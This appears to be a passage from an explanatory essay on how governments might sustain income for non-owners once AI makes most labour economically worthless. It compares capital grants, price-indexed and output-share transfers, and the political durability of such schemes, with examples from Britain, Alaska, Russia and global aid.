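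Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide capital instead of cash. People might save too little if they were used to living on wages. Widely spread ownership could protect everyone from a few people with dangerous amounts of power. A large public fund could also invest more cheaply and buy into private companies that small savers can't. Funds and shareholders also have an advantage over tax collectors, because they receive dividends even if a company moves abroad.

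Growiec and colleagues warn that giving people shares would lose its effect if they could sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply. A few businessmen soon controlled much of the country's industry, although later insider deals also contributed to this.

### Fixed amounts and fixed shares

The rule for raising a transfer may matter more than its starting size. Suppose non-owners receive 20 when output is 100, and spend 6 on land and 14 on ordinary goods. If output and the price of land rise 100-fold while the price of ordinary goods stays the same, the same land and goods cost 614.

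| How the transfer rises | New transfer | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| With the price of ordinary goods | 20 | 3% of the old standard of living |
| With a price index that gives land a weight of 10% | 218 | 36% of it |
| With recipients' own living costs | 614 | All of it |
| With total output | 2,000 | The same land and 100 times as many ordinary goods |

A fixed share of output keeps up with any price that rises no faster than output, so a government does not have to predict which goods will become scarce. Tying payments to an official price index can fail because the index reflects average spending, and owners spend a smaller part of their budgets on basic housing. But the value of a fixed share falls in a recession, and each person gets less of it if the population grows.

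Britain's state pension shows how much the rule for raising payments matters. In 1980 the government linked the basic pension to prices instead of average earnings. By 2008 the pension still bought as much as before, but it had fallen from about 26% of average earnings to about 16%. Parliament later restored the link to earnings, and pensioners, who vote in large numbers, have since defended it.

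Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than output. They see an advantage in capital grants, which they say automatically rise with the capital stock. This is true of a fund that always holds a fixed share of all capital, but not of a one-time grant to people who spend all the income while owners reinvest theirs, because the recipients' share then shrinks every year. To prevent this, companies would have to keep issuing new shares to the public.

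### Whether transfers would last

Many people, including L Rudolf L, doubt that any of these arrangements would survive once most people's work had lost its value. Trammell and Ho note that city life and literacy, which spread with industry, also made it easier for workers to strike if they were denied political representation.

But Trammell and Ho think such doubts may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work has little economic value, such as the old, the disabled and the destitute. The rich also make each other pay taxes, because a rich person who evades them faces courts and police that other rich people help to fund. Such a system could in principle continue forever. Private giving could last in the same way if owners cooperated only with other owners who gave, but they know of nobody who proposes to rely on that.

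Pensioners are a weak example of people without economic value, however, because most of them used to work and today's workers expect to grow old. Disabled people of working age are a closer comparison, and rich countries spend only about 2% of output on them, compared with about 8% on pensions. But non-owners would be a majority of voters almost everywhere, which disabled people have never been. Their votes would protect them as long as the people who controlled the machines, including armed ones, obeyed elected governments.

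Even in a democracy, a legal formula does not fully protect a guaranteed share. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor cut the payment from about $2,000 to about $1,000. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, and politicians have argued over the amount nearly every year since. But the fund has survived, and no governor has ended the dividend.

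Owning shares gives people a stronger legal claim than a yearly vote on benefits, but courts still have to enforce that claim. Trammell and Ho therefore consider an extreme option in which each citizen owns some actual machines and can switch them off. People could then withhold capital as strikers once withheld work. They acknowledge that doing this badly would carry immense risks, since a criminal or a foreign government could use the same switches to shut down a power station.

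None of these safeguards would automatically cover people in other countries. A worker in Malawi can't vote in American elections and has no claim on a Norwegian fund. Unless governments with AI wealth agreed to share it abroad, that worker would depend on today's donors, who have not yet given the 0.28% of world output needed to end extreme poverty.
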